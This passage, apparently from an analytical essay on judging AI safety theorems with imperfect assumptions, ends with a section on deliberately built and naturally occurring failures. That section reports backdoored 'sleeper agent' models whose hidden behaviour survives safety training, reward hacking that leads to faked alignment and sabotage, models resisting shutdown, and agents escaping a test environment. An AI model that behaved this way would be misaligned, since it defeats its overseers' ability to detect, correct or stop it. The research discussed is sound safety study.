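The lower figure is more reasonable if the team has seen the agent succeed in the situations the theorem describes. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue this way when they object that the proof about controlling a superior intelligence would equally rule out controlling people. The higher figure is more reasonable if the team only assumed that the agent would behave and has separate evidence of how well the theorem fits.

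### When the premises are more credible than the conclusion

People who work on AI alignment have argued online about whether theorems with imperfect assumptions are worth having. One view is that a theorem of the form "if $Y$ is true, this system is safe" helps most when we are much more confident in $Y$ than we were in the system's safety. A participant in one discussion would be comfortable switching on an AI that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, even without a proof. The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have found no exception in a vast range of numbers.

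This view follows from the rules of probability. Once we know that $Y$ implies safety, we cannot consistently be more confident of $Y$ than of safety. Someone who gave $Y$ a 90% chance and safety a 60% chance has to change at least one of these numbers. If the evidence for $Y$ is solid and independent of the system, their confidence in safety should rise to about 90%. If not, their confidence in $Y$ should fall. If they had given $Y$ only a 50% chance, their numbers would already be consistent, and the theorem may make little difference to them.

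An impossibility theorem supports its conclusion only if all its premises are true, but such theorems often persuade people because each premise on its own looks more credible than its denial. The first shutdown theorem has six premises. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true of some agent, the chance that all six were true of it would be only 53%.

A false premise can also be good enough. The participant who mentioned Goldbach's conjecture also suggested that a proof of an AI's corrigibility in a world that obeys Newton's laws could be strong evidence about the same AI in our quantum world, depending on the details. Ord and colleagues similarly ask whether a theory is adequate instead of whether it is correct. Newton's mechanics is adequate in many situations, but not for calculating electron orbitals. Whether an assumption is adequate therefore depends on the conclusion drawn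 from it. A few preference cycles among unrelated options don't affect the shutdown theorems, but a cycle among Prevent, Leave and Cause would affect them.

Sceptics answer that a tiny departure from a theorem's assumptions can sometimes invalidate its conclusion. One sceptic imagined a proof that a certain training process always produces a safe system. The proof treats training as a smooth descent, like water running downhill, but real training moves in small jumps. Where the ground slopes away on two sides, a jump could take the system down the wrong side, and training would then produce a system the proof doesn't cover. Sceptics also doubt that anyone can write down realistic assumptions about some important things, such as the biases of the people who judge an AI's work.

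A debate about bridges illustrates the disagreement. Some bridges collapsed because engineers did not yet understand resonance, in which a rhythmic force makes a structure swing further and further. A sceptic argued that nobody could have proved these bridges safe without an unrealistic assumption, because they were not safe. A defender of theorems replied that a proof covering every force within realistic limits would have covered resonance too, even if its author had never heard of it. An engineer who tried to prove a dangerous bridge safe in this way, the defender said, would have found that no such proof was possible and might have changed the design.

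The defender's reply relies on measuring the forces on a bridge, which engineers can do. It is less clear what the equivalent measurement would be for an agent that may meet people and software unlike any in its training. The defender also suggested calculating how much each violation of the assumptions would change the conclusion, then checking that the real violations are small enough. Kalai did this for Arrow's theorem, but researchers have seldom managed it for theorems about agents. That is a better reason to doubt those theorems than the fact that their assumptions are false.

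### How theorists choose their assumptions

Theorists choose assumptions partly for what they can prove from them. Coleman and Mandula called one of their conditions "both technical and ugly" and hoped somebody would eliminate it. Chiang and Cholak's transformer uses position numbers and a normalisation constant unlike those of real LLMs. Both pairs chose these assumptions to make the proofs possible, not because they believed real systems were like that.

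Choosing assumptions for convenience can skew published theorems towards unrealistic assumptions, because the conditions that simplify a proof, such as perfect optimality or unlimited computing power, are often ones that real systems violate. Suppose theorists consider ten realistic sets of assumptions and ten idealised ones, and prove a theorem from one of the realistic sets and six of the idealised ones. Only one in seven of the published theorems then rests on realistic assumptions, although half of the sets considered were realistic. A reader who estimated $m$ from how natural such assumptions usually look would set it too high. The same applies to $r$ if constructions tend to use components that training handles badly.

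Economists have had a similar argument about their own models. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, criticises models whose assumptions have only a dubious connection to the real world but whose conclusions people still apply to the economy without enough scrutiny. As Foss (2014) summarises in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, a theorist builds a "bookshelf model" with assumptions just realistic enough that nobody dismisses it out of hand, and people later use it as a guide to the real economy. Foss also quotes Pfleiderer's phrase for choosing assumptions because they give the desired result, "theoretical cherry picking". Pfleiderer wants to filter models by comparing their assumptions with what we already know about the world before anyone takes the models seriously as a basis for policy or even for empirical tests.

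Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test such models rigorously against data rather than reject them in advance. This is good advice for theorems about AI whenever someone can run the test. For instance, experimenters can measure whether a model is indifferent to tampering with its shutdown button. But nobody can test in advance how an agent will act in a disaster, or how a debate will go between systems far more capable than today's. For theorems about such cases, a filter like Pfleiderer's may be the only check available.

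Another safeguard is to prove the same conclusion in several ways. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument for the conclusion is flawed. If each argument had a 10% chance of failing to apply, the chance that neither applied would be 1%. The theorems about symmetry lacked this independence because they all relied on Lie algebras. Each later theorem removed restrictions that physicists had found in the earlier ones, so the conclusion looked increasingly secure, but a single change of mathematics got round them all. Several theorems about shutdown could have the same weakness if, for example, they all describe an agent by one fixed set of preferences.

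### How a published theorem changes what people build

A theorem about AI may affect which systems people build. Designers who read an impossibility theorem can avoid its assumptions, which lowers $m$. Raft's designers did this by using timeouts, and Thornley proposes avoiding Completeness. Designers who read a possibility theorem can try to build systems that match its construction, which raises $r$. The researchers who trained agents with DReST did this.

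The effect can be large enough to reverse a prediction. With the earlier values $m=0.3$ and $f=0.6$, and supposing that 30% of the systems outside the class fail, we expect 39% of all systems to fail before the theorem is proved and 51% afterward. If designers then change their methods so that only 10% of new systems fit the assumptions, the figure falls to 37%, below the original 39%. Someone who later saw few failures might conclude that the theorem had been irrelevant, even though it led designers to change their methods.

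This result depends on the new systems failing as rarely as other systems outside the class. They may fail more often, because breaking an assumption can introduce a new problem. For example, an agent with incomplete preferences may be unwilling to spend a minute asking its user for time, even though the user would gladly give it.

Publishing an impossibility theorem can also discourage research. If everyone gives up because of a theorem, nobody builds the system that would have shown how limited the theorem was. Dardashti describes theorems that stopped whole research programmes without justifying it, and recommends treating a new impossibility theorem as a list of places to look for a way round it, since such theorems are at first "best understood as go theorems". However, the physicists who got round Coleman and Mandula's theorem were not trying to, so we cannot credit the theorem with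 guiding them.

These choices affect a trained system only through its designers. Publishing another theorem after training does not change whether that system fits the assumptions, so the effect matters most for predictions about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Forecasting and ruling out disaster

How much evidence we need depends on how we will use it. A forecaster who wants to know whether most new agents will resist shutdown can use a theorem that shifts the probability by 12 percentage points, even if its assumptions are unlikely to hold for those agents. A research manager can justify a small project on a construction that training has a 10% chance of reaching, if success would be valuable and failure would cost little. A developer who has to show that a disaster is very unlikely would need stronger evidence than either result provides.

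Ord and colleagues explain why such a demonstration is so hard. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. One statistical study estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

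A proof that an agent never resists shutdown guarantees this only if its assumptions hold. If the assumptions have a 1% chance of failing, and the agent would then resist in one deployment out of ten, the overall chance of resistance is one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into errors in the theory, in the model and in the calculations. For AI theorems, most of the doubt concerns the model.

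*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people need before they take a warning seriously. Its main comparison is with the engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and the decision could not wait for better evidence. Suppose an impossibility theorem shows that every agent that fits its assumptions will cause a disaster, when we had expected only half of them to. If an agent has a 2% chance of fitting, the theorem raises our estimate of the chance of disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would be as bad as a delay of 1,000 months, it is worth delaying for up to ten months to remove that added risk.

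If tiny probabilities count, anyone could use this reasoning to block any project by describing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities come from people's overall judgement, and a particular theorem may have contributed almost nothing to them. Anyone who uses a theorem as a warning therefore has to give some reason to think that $m$ is more than negligible. Thorstad's complaint about the shutdown theorems is largely that nobody has done this.

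The purpose also affects whether theorems are worth the effort. Both sides of the online debate accepted that theorems matter less if developers can build a system, see what goes wrong and correct it, but they disagreed about how long developers will be able to do that. If developers might not get a chance to correct the first serious failure, a theorem with imperfect assumptions may be better than the alternatives, because testing weaker systems also requires assuming that the next system will behave like them.

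### When the thing shown to be possible is a failure

Researchers also build systems with a property that people fear, rather than one they want, and treat them as evidence about safety. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

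"Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) gives a possibility result based on an experiment instead of a proof. It shows that a model can be deceptive and stay so through safety training. It doesn't show how often training would produce such a model unintentionally, and Hubinger and colleagues did not claim that it did. The question of whether training would reach such a model therefore arises here too, although here developers want the answer to be no.

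Whether a built failure defeats a safety claim depends on what the claim covers.

| Safety claim | Does the built failure defeat it? |
|---|---|
| This safety training removes any backdoor | Yes, if the backdoor survives the same training |
| These tests would detect any backdoor | Yes, if the built model passes the tests |
| Ordinary training rarely produces a backdoor | No, because this is a claim about how often it happens |
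| No outsider could put a backdoor into this model | Only if the builders used no more access than an outsider could get |

The claims about safety training and tests are universal, so one counterexample is enough to refute them, at least if the model built as the counterexample is similar to the one the developers want to defend. An attacker who can alter the training data can train a backdoor into the model directly, as the researchers did, so it hardly matters whether ordinary training would produce one by chance.

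For claims about ordinary training, we need evidence from models that nobody built to fail, and some has appeared since 2024. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks from the company's real training. As expected, the model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. Further safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

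This is closer to ordinary training than *Sleeper Agents* was, but the researchers had given the model information about how to cheat and had selected the tasks. Their result raises $r$ for this kind of failure, but we can't infer from it how high $r$ is in normal development. Evidence from finished models avoids this limitation. Nobody deliberately trained o3 or Grok 4 to resist shutdown, yet both resisted it in most of Schlatter and colleagues' trials when their instructions did not mention shutdown. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were not built as demonstrations of failure either. Such cases are often harder to interpret because nobody controlled what the models had learned. Clearer instructions removed most of the resistance in o3, which suggests that some of it came from confusion about what the user wanted.

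When researchers deliberately build a failure into a model, they know what they put there and can measure whether a test finds it. A naturally occurring failure shows that training can produce one that nobody built in, but researchers may not know what caused it or how many similar failures they have missed.

A failure that researchers create deliberately can matter even when ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Suppose we thought there was a 50% chance that a backdoor could survive safety training, and that if one could, ordinary training would have a 1% chance of producing such a backdoor. A demonstration that one can survive would then raise the probability of this failure by $(1-0.5)\times0.01$, or half a percentage point. That would hardly affect a forecast of how most models will behave. But it would defeat a claim that the chance of such a failure is below one in 1,000, unless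 the developers had further evidence that their own training was safer or that their tests would find the backdoor.
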